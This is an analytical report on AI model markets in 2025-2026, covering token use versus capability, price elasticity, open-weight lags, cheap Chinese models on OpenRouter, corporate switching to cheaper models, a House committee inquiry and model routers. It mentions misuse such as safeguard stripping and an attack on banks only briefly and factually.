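Most tokens go to models well below the top of the index, which suggests that buyers don't want the most capable model at any price. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but at least nine-tenths of the tokens that Demirer and colleagues could match to a score went to models at about 0.6 or below, and the median was 0.44. Azure's customers also did most of their work with models below the frontier.

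The models people used and the prices they paid varied with the work. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32. For each million tokens that a model read, customers paid an average of $1.40 for search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results), 17 cents for translation and only 16 cents for legal work. The low price for legal work counts against the idea that buyers pay for quality wherever mistakes have serious consequences, although the category may include a lot of routine document sorting.

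Over the same year, buyers moved to much better models. The median token they used came from a model that scored 0.30 in January 2025 and from one that scored 0.44 in December, while the average price they paid stayed near $1 per million tokens read and between $2 and $4 per million written. The December median was well above the 0.24 scored by GPT-4, the world's leading model until about April 2024, but still well below the score of the current leader.

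Buyers can avoid frontier models and still get better models over time, because models improve across the whole price range. For example, a hypothetical shop that always pays $1 per million tokens gets a model that scores 0.30 in January and one that scores 0.44 by December, though neither is the best model available at the time.

Closed developers make it easy to upgrade because they tend to keep the same price when they replace a model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models fell little. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that new models rarely draw their users from another developer. By contrast, cheap models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 took little use from the leading models when they launched, and seem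 mostly to have added new use.

Some of the rise in the median may come from a changing mix of work. Programming, which uses the highest-scoring models, made up nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so its growth would raise the median even if no customer upgraded. The Claude example is better evidence of upgrading because it tracks one model's use as its successor arrives.

If most people use models that are less capable than the best ones, they benefit from a safer training method only when developers also apply it to cheaper models.

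#### Are buyers of cheap models loyal?

In Tsoy's model, competing providers keep up their safety investment only if clients find it hard to switch. Aubakirova and colleagues have some evidence on switching. About 40% of the customers who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month, while no group of Gemini 2.0 Flash users stayed in comparable numbers. They argue that a model keeps customers when it is the first to solve a problem those customers care about, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash entered the "good enough" market from the start and so didn't lock customers in.

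If that is right, sellers of adequate models have less reason to make long-term investments in safety, because the customers whose spending would recover the cost may soon leave. But the retention data only partly fit this explanation. One of the most loyal groups was the first wave of customers for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sold at a low price. Customers who move to the same developer's next model also stop using the old one, so they can leave a model quickly and still be loyal to its developer.

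Azure's records suggest that most firms do not choose a model separately for each task. In mid-2025 about half used only one model in a given month, and most of the others used one model for more than 90% of their work. Software that picks a model for each request could change this.

### Two estimates of how buyers respond to price

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1%. The two OpenRouter studies arrive at very different figures:

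| Study design | Effect of a 10% price cut on use | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Different hosts of the same model, day by day | about 12% more | −1.11 |
| Different models, compared on one chart | 0.5–0.7% more | about −0.06 |

Demirer and colleagues produced the larger estimate by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model, which change their prices at different times. The model's quality is the same at every host, so if one host cuts its price and the others do not, any extra use of that host is probably a response to the price. The researchers had 32,539 daily observations of this kind. They estimated an elasticity of −0.55 without accounting for differences between models, −1.08 when comparing hosts of the same model, and −1.11 when also allowing for each host's usual popularity.

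The smaller estimate comes from Aubakirova and colleagues, who plotted each model's total use against its price and drew a line through the points. The line is nearly flat, but better models usually cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and had about one and a half times the use. If the line showed cause and effect, a developer could multiply its price by ten and lose only about 13% of its use. The researchers did not attempt a causal analysis.

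The chart shows that a low price is not enough to sell a model. Qwen 2 7B Instruct cost about five cents per million tokens, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used roughly 9,000 times as much.

The estimate from hosts is the more credible of the two, but it covers only switching between hosts of the same model, not leaving a frontier model for an adequate one, which means giving up some capability. It also excludes closed models, whose prices hardly vary between sellers. Part of the response may come from OpenRouter's own software, which sends many requests to cheaper hosts when the customer has not chosen one.

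Subject to those limits, the estimate suggests that a host could raise prices to pay for safeguards without losing much revenue. If a host raised its price by 10% to fund better misuse filters, an elasticity of −1.11 implies that it would sell about 10% fewer tokens and lose only about 1% of its revenue. Its processing costs would also fall. The loss could be larger once customers have had time to switch, and the calculation assumes that they do not mind the filters themselves.

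### Prices at the top and bottom of the market

The price of a fixed capability can fall without every model getting cheaper. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 prices from major model releases between 2020 and early 2026 and sorted them into three tiers, based on market position and the price per million input tokens. The title refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

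| Tier | Nominal price range | Time for price to halve | Variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid-tier | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

The flagship trend explains so little of the variation in prices that its halving time means almost nothing. Flagship prices went up and down as developers introduced new kinds of model. In late 2024, for example, OpenAI charged $15 for o1, which reasoned at length before answering. A few months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged 55 cents for its own reasoning model, R1. Du takes this as a sign that o1's high price reflected market power more than the cost of running it.

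Even in the economy tier, prices took much longer to halve than the ten weeks implied by a thousandfold fall in two years. The figures differ because Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model that could match a fixed score, while Du tracked what sellers charged for models in each tier, and those models kept improving. Buyers received much of the progress as better models at similar prices, which also helps explain why the average price they paid stayed flat.

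Du's tiers are too loose to support precise conclusions. Sorting models by price creates part of the result, because a flagship model that becomes cheap enough drops out of the flagship tier. The boundaries also don't seem to have been firm, since the fitted mid-tier price starts at about $61, far above the tier's $5 ceiling. The broad contrast is still believable, because many companies can supply last year's capability but only a few can supply this year's.

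By autumn 2026 the tiers had moved closer together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was among the most capable models on sale, but its price of $4 per million tokens read would make it mid-tier under Du's limits. In October the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched a competitor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Opus 5.5. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for each of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

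A 50% discount is much smaller than the 87% that Demirer and colleagues found a year earlier. This is a single comparison, and it uses Moonshot's own launch price, set before other hosts could download the model and offer it for less. But it suggests that a developer can charge more for an open-weight model that comes close to the frontier.

### How far open-weight models lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how long a buyer must wait before anyone can download a model with a given capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

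The research group Epoch AI lists several of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. The table shows them beside Raschka's.

| Date | What the estimate compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
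| December 2026 | General capability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| December 2026 | General capability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |

These figures do not form a single trend because they come from different tests. The lag also changes with release dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. Developers may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

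A lag of three to six months is short for ordinary buyers. Anyone satisfied with last spring's best model can already download a comparable one. In Gan's race model, that would reduce the reward for being first, provided that customers switch once the cheaper model appears.

For people worried about misuse, the lag between frontier and open-weight models is the time they have to prepare before others can run a capability without the original developer's safeguards. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October was GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was half a year behind the frontier but evidently still good enough to be useful to attackers. Epoch AI found that it could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

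### Who gets the tokens and who gets the money

Cheap models took over much of the traffic on OpenRouter, a model marketplace, in 2026. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Most of the new traffic came from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task. The share of tokens sent by accounts that OpenRouter classes as agentic rose from 19% to 79% over the same period.

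In the week ending November 22, six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026). *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API por* (2026), from the Chinese state-run site China.org.cn, gives the figures for each of them. The percentages below are shares of the 210 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled that week.

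| Model | Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 65.1 | 31% |
| V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 15.4 | 7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 12.2 | 6% |
| Hy4 Flash | Tencent | 10.2 | 5% |
| M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 4.3 | 2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4.1 | 2% |
| Three American models combined | OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia | 19.2 | 9% |
| All models outside the top nine | various | about 80 | 38% |

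Five of the six Chinese models are called "Flash", a name developers generally give to their faster, cheaper versions. Two versions of one DeepSeek model handled 38% of all tokens, more than all open-weight models combined handled at the end of 2025. Comparisons between China and the United States are uncertain because the country totals count only the top nine models. The totals also swing from week to week. The American total rose 30% from the previous week, while the Chinese total fell 7%.

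Spending follows a different pattern from token use. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), also from China.org.cn, reports that writing software to a given plan accounted for 16.2% of spending on OpenRouter, the largest share of any type of task. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. DeepSeek's Flash models, which led by a wide margin in tokens, were not in the top two. Opus 5.5 was also tied for first place on Epoch AI's capability index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

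Cheap models' share of tokens exceeds their share of spending mainly because they cost less per token. If a cheap model handles 90% of tokens at $0.20 per million and a frontier model handles the other 10% at $4 per million, the frontier model accounts for 69% of spending. Agents widen the gap because they repeatedly reread their earlier work, which adds vast numbers of tokens without a matching increase in finished tasks. Free trials add tokens but no spending.

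Token counts are more relevant than spending to the spread of model behaviors, although they include tokens that agents use to reread files, which involve little contact with people. By that measure, the habits and safeguards of a few cheap Chinese models now matter a great deal on OpenRouter. Spending matters more for developers' incentives, and demand for the best models was still strong enough in late 2026 to reward a company near the frontier, at least for software work.

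#### How OpenRouter differs from the rest of the market

OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for running models when Nagle and Yue studied it in 2025. Azure's AI service processed about as many tokens in one quarter of that year as OpenRouter did in the whole year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who build apps, often at young companies, and over half of its use comes from outside the United States. Programming is overrepresented in the data, which leave out ordinary chat subscriptions and companies that buy directly from a developer.

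These customers can also change models more easily than most, because one account gives them access to every model on OpenRouter. A bank that has spent months getting a single supplier through its security review cannot switch as quickly. OpenRouter's figures therefore probably exaggerate how fast the wider market moves to cheaper models. But they can also understate the move, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers buys no tokens and appears in none of these records.

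## What companies say about switching to cheaper models

Companies that switched to cheaper models in 2026 usually cited the size of their AI bills. Tokens were getting cheaper, but finishing a task was getting more expensive, according to a June Reuters story in Inside Retail. Tasks involved more steps and longer inputs, and developers were replacing flat subscriptions with charges based on use. Uber spent its annual AI budget in about four months.

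### Five companies that switched

Most companies that described a switch moved work to open-weight models. The table compares five of them. The AT&T entry draws on PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) and on Gergely's writing in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers that also covers Pinterest and Uber. Tinder's details come from 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on a Financial Times report. Lindy's details come from NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

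| Company | Work moved to open-weight models | Work kept on frontier models | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | About 40%, including summaries of existing code | Complex tasks such as writing code | 2% lower, no method given |
| Pinterest | Pinterest Assistant | Not stated | "Superior", no figures |
| Tinder | Some requests from users | Not itemized | None given |
| Lindy | All | None | Better on many tasks, no figures |
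| Uber | Some coding work | Not itemized | Weekly tests on real work |

AT&T gave the most detailed numbers. Mark Austin, the vice president who oversees its employees' AI, said the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks fell by as much as 56% after the company began using a router, software that decides which model answers each request. Quality fell by 2%. Austin's 56% was the largest saving on certain tasks, though Gergely describes it as a cut in AT&T's whole AI bill. AT&T aims only to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat, according to Holmes in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*.

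PYMNTS reported in August that AT&T's next target was 60% to 70% of employees' queries "in the coming years", while 机器之心 reported in October that it was 70% of AI work within a year. AT&T has a clear financial motive. It uses 45 billion tokens a day, which would cost about $66 million a year before discounts at $4 per million tokens, the average the bank Citi gives for top models.

How much a 2% loss of quality matters depends on the task. If it means two more failures in every hundred tasks, and the full 56% saving applies, switching is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than 28 times what the frontier model cost per task (0.56 ÷ 0.02 = 28). That limit is $2.80 for a summary that used to cost $0.10 and $28 for a coding job that used to cost $1. Many pieces of working code are worth more than $28, so AT&T's decision to move summaries to cheaper models and keep complex coding on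 frontier models fits this calculation.

Pinterest's chief executive, William Ready, told investors that open models cost the company less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. Gergely restates this as spending $8 on what used to cost $100, but Ready did not say that Pinterest had ever paid the higher price. His figure may also leave out the cost of training, which matters because Pinterest retrains open models on its own data and credits that data for their performance. Retraining also makes Pinterest partly responsible for how the models behave.

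At Tinder, the projected cost of a year's AI use rose from $1 million in January to $10 million in July. At that rate, switching to a model that cost a tenth as much would offset only six months of growth. Vinay Kuruvila, Tinder's chief technology officer, said he did not want to see another tenfold rise. He also said that frontier models such as Claude Fable and OpenAI's Astra were already capable enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. Today's cheap models may handle a smaller share, but his estimate suggests that Tinder will have little reason to pay extra for those tasks once open-weight models match the frontier models he named. Based on recent lags, that could take only a few months.

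Lindy, a startup whose AI assistants manage people's email and calendars, made the most complete switch. It had been paying Anthropic more than it paid its two dozen or so employees. In June it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which its founder, Flo Crivello, described as "just 10x cheaper". The venture investor Tunguz quotes an announcement in which Lindy also reported better performance on "many core use cases". Lindy did not say how it measured this or which uses got worse.

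Uber described its testing better than the other companies did. It benchmarks the available frontier and open models every week on real work and gives smaller tasks to cheaper models. A code review costs at most $0.30 with an open-weight model and between $0.50 and $2.50 with a frontier one. This approach, along with changes such as shorter inputs and less reasoning, cut Uber's cost per request by 34% and its cost per session by 52%. Uber reported no noticeable change in the quality of the code.

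But Uber's total spending has stayed flat since March because its staff use AI more. If the 52% saving covers the same period, they now run about twice as many sessions. Tunguz quotes a similar account from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where costs stayed roughly flat in some cases while token use kept growing. More use means more failures unless the failure rate falls.

Comment.io, a young company building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, decided against using a cheaper model. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, told NPR that a cheaper model was not worth it if his team had to spend two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. He also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling subscriptions at a large discount, and that he would start evaluating Chinese and open-source models when the discount ended.

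### Surveys found much less switching

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at large companies, published by the investment firm a16z in January 2026. More than a third preferred closed models, citing how fast model quality was changing, a shortage of AI staff and data security. Some of the others may have had no preference, rather than preferring open models.

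Companies can also prefer closed models without preferring frontier models. Wang and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's customers still used earlier models because those models continued to "work well enough". Anthropic's customers were more eager to use new releases, and 75% of them had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production.

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 and found that open-source models' share of large companies' use had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Chinese open models had only 1%. Menlo calculated these shares from what respondents said about their own workloads, weighted by company size, and treats them as a rough measure of spending. If the shares do track spending, they understate how much work cheap models do, because the same work costs less on a cheap model.

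Both investors own stakes in developers that benefit if large companies see closed models as the normal choice, a16z in OpenAI and Menlo in Anthropic. Menlo has also invested in the marketplace OpenRouter, so it does not benefit only from closed models. Wang and colleagues disclose the OpenAI stake and compare some of their results with outside data. They also warn that their respondents were not a random sample and may be ahead of other companies in using AI.

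The surveys are also old for a market that changed so much in 2026. 机器之心 reports that the open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Tully and colleagues had described programmers as "quite price-insensitive", but within a year Uber and AT&T were cutting the cost of programming with AI. AT&T still paid for frontier models to write complex code.

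But some of the gap between interest and use remained in August 2026. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, said that month that he did not see open-weight use "at scale", even though it was one of the three subjects clients raised most. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, also quotes an economist at Ramp, a business-spending company, who called the growth "marginal but meaningful". Likens was giving an impression from his work with clients, and both his clients and Ramp's customers may not be typical companies.

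Kulp's interviews suggest why AT&T and Uber might be unusual. An open-weight model can be expensive to set up, because the company must choose, host and test it and decide who oversees it. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, said the effort becomes worthwhile when a company has heavy traffic and data from its own users. A smaller firm may reasonably keep paying a frontier developer to do that work. Smartsheet, which sells work-management software, mostly used models from Anthropic and Amazon and was only exploring open-weight ones.

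### What buyers mean by safety

In a 2024 survey, Menlo asked companies why they had moved to a new model, and 46% named security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities (quoted in Willison, 2024). The first two figures are too close to show that safety mattered more than price. "Security and safety" was also a single answer, so it could cover anything from keeping customer records private to having a model that refuses to help a criminal.

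Menlo's 2025 report has no equivalent figure. The closest newer evidence is a16z's survey, in which the executives who preferred closed models cited data security. Data security protects the buyer and has little to do with whether a model flatters its users or harms other people.

Concern about data security can also lead some buyers to open-weight models and others to closed ones. Digital Realty, a data center company, runs open-weight models on private hardware for its most sensitive work because it does not want customer data to reach an outside developer. Some of a16z's respondents chose closed models for the same stated reason. A developer that spent more on refusal training would not attract either group on data security grounds.

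Large companies sometimes put security ahead of price. AT&T uses open models from Nvidia, Meta and Google, but had not adopted any from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot while it studied the risks. Reuters reported that security concerns had kept DeepSeek out of many large businesses. Such concerns give developers only a weak reason to make models safer if buyers judge a model by its developer's country, which the developer cannot change, rather than by how the model behaves in tests.

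A few buyers do talk about how models behave, mostly as it affects their own products. Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear, which sells tools for software teams, told Kulp that models can carry their creators' biases. He was not very worried because he thought political biases would probably not affect the technical tasks he had in mind. Harman Kaur of Tanium, a cybersecurity company, said Chinese open-weight models tended to perform better, but she did not know whether her company should offer them to customers.

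### The House committee chairs' findings

The Republican chairs of two US House committees spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In results published on November 20, the chairs found that companies adopt Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

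Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main in-house model, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

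DoorDash had made "non-trivial" use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so the client fees that motivate safety spending in Tsoy's model are missing. Alibaba therefore has no direct financial reason to make Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges safer, though Airbnb has a reason to, because it would lose customers over bad support.

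#### The security objections

The chairs worry mainly about dependence. They compare Chinese AI models to cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which became the target of a $5 billion removal program created by Congress. They also note that some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. DoorDash's evidence makes the comparison look overstated for now, since six months is much less than the years it took to replace telephone equipment. But a company that keeps building products around one model could still find it harder to switch later.

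The objection about hidden origins is stronger. A company can download, adapt and rename a model, then sell it inside another product without disclosing its origin. Cursor's customers could not consider the risks of a Moonshot model when they did not know they were using one. The chairs recommend a standard for recording a model's origin, which would help buyers whichever country the model came from.

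In an April letter to Airbnb from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs also argued that Chinese models manipulate and suppress information, as Chinese law requires. Political censorship probably matters little when an Airbnb guest asks for a refund, but it could matter more for Cursor. The November report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

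The lawmakers were also concerned about data security in April, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Running a downloaded model on American computers, as Airbnb does, largely addresses the concern that customer data will go to the model's developer in China, but it does not remove any flaws the model acquired in training.

The chairs also warn that attackers can strip the safeguards from a capable open-weight model for a few thousand dollars. That risk would remain even if every American company stopped using Chinese models, because anyone could still download them.

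*House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, quotes a July letter in which the committee chairs acknowledge why companies use Chinese models, which they say can offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization". The chairs want the United States to build a competitive open-weight alternative, and they wrote the letter with that policy in view.

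Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was harsher. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), he said companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". AT&T's caution about Chinese models is a counterexample. Montgomery's description fits better when someone other than the company bears the consequences of a failure.

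### What companies have little reason to report

The savings in these accounts are probably larger than a typical company would get, because companies choose which results to share. Ready was speaking to investors, who like to hear that costs are falling, and Lindy's announcement was also publicity for Lindy. A company that switched back because a cheaper model made too many mistakes has less reason to announce it.

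Some companies also keep successful switches quiet. NPR found many companies wary of publicizing their use of Chinese models because of the politics, and Anysphere did not initially disclose which model Composer 2 was built on. Published accounts can therefore make switching look more profitable and less common than it is, so counting them cannot show how many companies have switched.

The companies' accounts are weakest as evidence about harm to other people. None of the five companies in the table reported an incident caused by its cheaper model, or a comparison of incidents before and after the switch. There may have been no incidents, or the companies may not have looked for them. Lindy's assistants, for example, handle email from people who never chose to use Lindy. If an assistant sent private information to the wrong person, the victim might never learn that a model was responsible,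 and Lindy's quality figures might not count it as a failure.

Companies' accounts of switching to cheaper models will not include the worst uses of those models. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited in the House chairs' foreword. The model was good enough for the attacker, and the banks and their customers bore the harm.

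## Automatic routing between cheap and expensive models

A company that installs a router, as AT&T did, sets a rule once for choosing models, and software then applies that rule thousands of times a day. If the rule leaves out safety, nobody considers safety when the software picks a model for a request.

### Two ways to build a router

A cascade tries the cheap model first:

1. The cheap model answers the request.
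2. A check scores the answer. For code, the check might be a set of automatic tests. For a written reply, it might be a small model trained to recognize poor answers.
3. If the answer passes, the user receives it. If it fails, the request escalates to the expensive model, which answers it again.

Suppose the cheap model costs $0.01 per request, the expensive one costs $0.10, and 20% of requests escalate. Every request uses the cheap model and one in five also uses the expensive one, so the average cost is $0.01 + 0.2 × $0.10 = $0.03, which is 70% less than using the expensive model for everything. If the check that decides whether to escalate is free, the cascade saves money as long as fewer than 90% of requests escalate, but users whose requests escalate have to wait for two answers.

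A bad check can make a cascade look cheaper. Suppose the cheap model gets 20% of requests wrong and the check catches half of those failures. Now 10% of requests escalate and the average cost drops to $0.02, but one request in ten returns a wrong answer that passed the check.

A predictive router chooses before any model answers:

1. A small program converts the request into numbers that represent its subject and wording.
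2. Using past results, the router estimates how well each model would answer and what each would cost.
3. It sends the request to one model, such as the cheapest one likely enough to succeed.

If a predictive router could identify exactly which 20% of requests were hard, the average cost would be 0.8 × $0.01 + 0.2 × $0.10 = $0.028 per request. Users would never have to wait for two answers, but the router doesn't check the answer, so it can't detect when the cheap model fails.

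Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced FrugalGPT, an early cascade, in 2023. RouteLLM, an early predictive router from 2024, learned from records of which answers people preferred. Newer routers often choose among a dozen or more models. According to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), these routers differ mainly in how they predict quality and cost, and they evaluate each message separately from the rest of the conversation.

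Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, work out how much a router can save when a frontier call costs 25 times as much as a cheap one. If a share φ of requests goes to the frontier model, the total cost falls by a factor of

25 ÷ (25φ + 1 − φ).

Sending 5% of requests to the frontier model makes the system 11.4 times cheaper than using that model for everything, and sending 2% makes it 16.9 times cheaper. But hard requests tend to be long. If each request in that 2% uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, the system is only about 1.5 times cheaper.

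The router must also distinguish hard requests from easy ones. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the frontier model is right 99% of the time, and the router cannot tell requests apart. It can correctly estimate that the cheap model has a 90% chance of being right on each request, but that gives it no basis for choosing which requests to send to the frontier model. To reach 98% accuracy overall, it would have to send 89% of them there, which would save only about 11% of the cost.

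### What routers save in tests

Published savings vary widely. The table compares results from *LLMRank* (2025), *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which calculates what a perfect router could achieve. It also includes a test by the legal AI company Harvey and the AI platform Fireworks, described in ZenML's *Hybrid Agent Architecture with Open-Source Workers and Frontier Advisors for Legal AI*.

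| Test | Compared with | Cost reduction | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMRank*, balanced setting | A GPT-4 version from 2023 | Over 90% | 1.8% lower |
| Li and colleagues, best result | GPT-5 | 31.7% | No lower |
| *The Capability Frontier*, perfect router | Best single model | 85% | Equal |
| Harvey and Fireworks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 18 tasks passed instead of 14, out of 100 |

The saving reported in *LLMRank* is so large partly because the old GPT-4 was expensive. In a more demanding comparison, Li and colleagues tested routers on 13 leading models and ten sets of questions, leaving out sets that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished the best models. Their results therefore probably understate what a company could save on routine work such as sorting email.

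Several routers in their test could not match GPT-5's accuracy at any setting. FrugalGPT was among those that struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The router from OpenRouter, a model marketplace, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models.

The 85% saving requires a perfect router, which knows in advance which model will do best on each question, so no buyer can achieve it. Real routers often fail to pick the right model when only one can answer. In a separate test with 20 small models, Li and colleagues found that two of the leading routers got only about 24% of questions right when no more than three of the models could answer them. Overall, the leading routers did about as well as a simple rule that sends each type of question to the model that is best at it. A company that sorts its work by hand, sending summaries to one model and complex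 code to another, may therefore already have much of the benefit.

#### Harvey's test

Harvey's system used open-weight models for most of the work and called a frontier model only at selected points. Running it on 100 legal tasks cost $368, compared with $954 for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. Opus cost 2.6 times as much overall and 3.3 times as much for each task that fully met the grading standard.

The gap between 18 passes and 14 is small enough to be chance, so the test is better evidence of lower cost than of higher quality. Both systems also fell short of the full standard on more than 80 of the 100 tasks, so a lawyer would have to check the work. The hybrid system saved about $5.86 per task, but 70 seconds of extra checking by a lawyer who bills $300 an hour would cancel that saving.

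Harvey still has good reason to care about cost, because one agent run can involve hundreds of calls to models and tools. According to ZenML's *Building Custom Cloud Agent Infrastructure for Legal AI at Scale*, Harvey's usage is rising steeply, and small or open-weight models can now comfortably handle a growing share of legal work.

#### How many companies use routers

Most companies had barely started routing by mid-2026. Arvind Jain, chief executive of Glean, which sells AI search tools to businesses, estimated that about 95% of companies' AI use still ran on the most expensive frontier models. Scott Wu of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said a good-enough model could make standardized tasks five to ten times more cost-efficient. Jinju Hong of the Korean outlet DigitalToday included both remarks in a June article that drew on a CNBC report.

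If both are right, companies could still move a lot of work to cheaper models. But Jain's figure is an estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with the Azure records, in which customers did most of their work on models below the frontier in 2025. Jain may have been counting each developer's main models, including older versions, as frontier models, or thinking of companies like Glean's customers.

### ChatGPT's router

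The largest public trial of routing began in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT for everyone with an account. GPT-5 switched automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned before answering. When the router chose the reasoning model, free users waited longer for an answer but did not pay for the extra computing.

The launch went badly. OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT on the same day, including GPT-4o, which many users were attached to. Willison (2025) recorded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. Within days it was available to all paying users. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, thought routing might still be the future of AI.

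Some users found the router opaque and unreliable, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Others suspected that OpenAI was using it to push costly requests onto cheaper models. OpenAI responded by adding a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes.

Use of the expensive reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

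On December 11, OpenAI ended this automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These hundreds of millions of people now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they chose to use reasoning. OpenAI said it made the change "to maximise choice", in a release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. Cutting costs is the likelier motive, and the one given in the headline of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. A source cited by The Decoder gave another reason, that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day.

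In January 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT faster again by reducing the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer at two of its settings. It did so because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", according to its *Model Release Notes*. By mid-2026, paying users could turn automatic switching on or off.

#### Did users prefer speed to quality?

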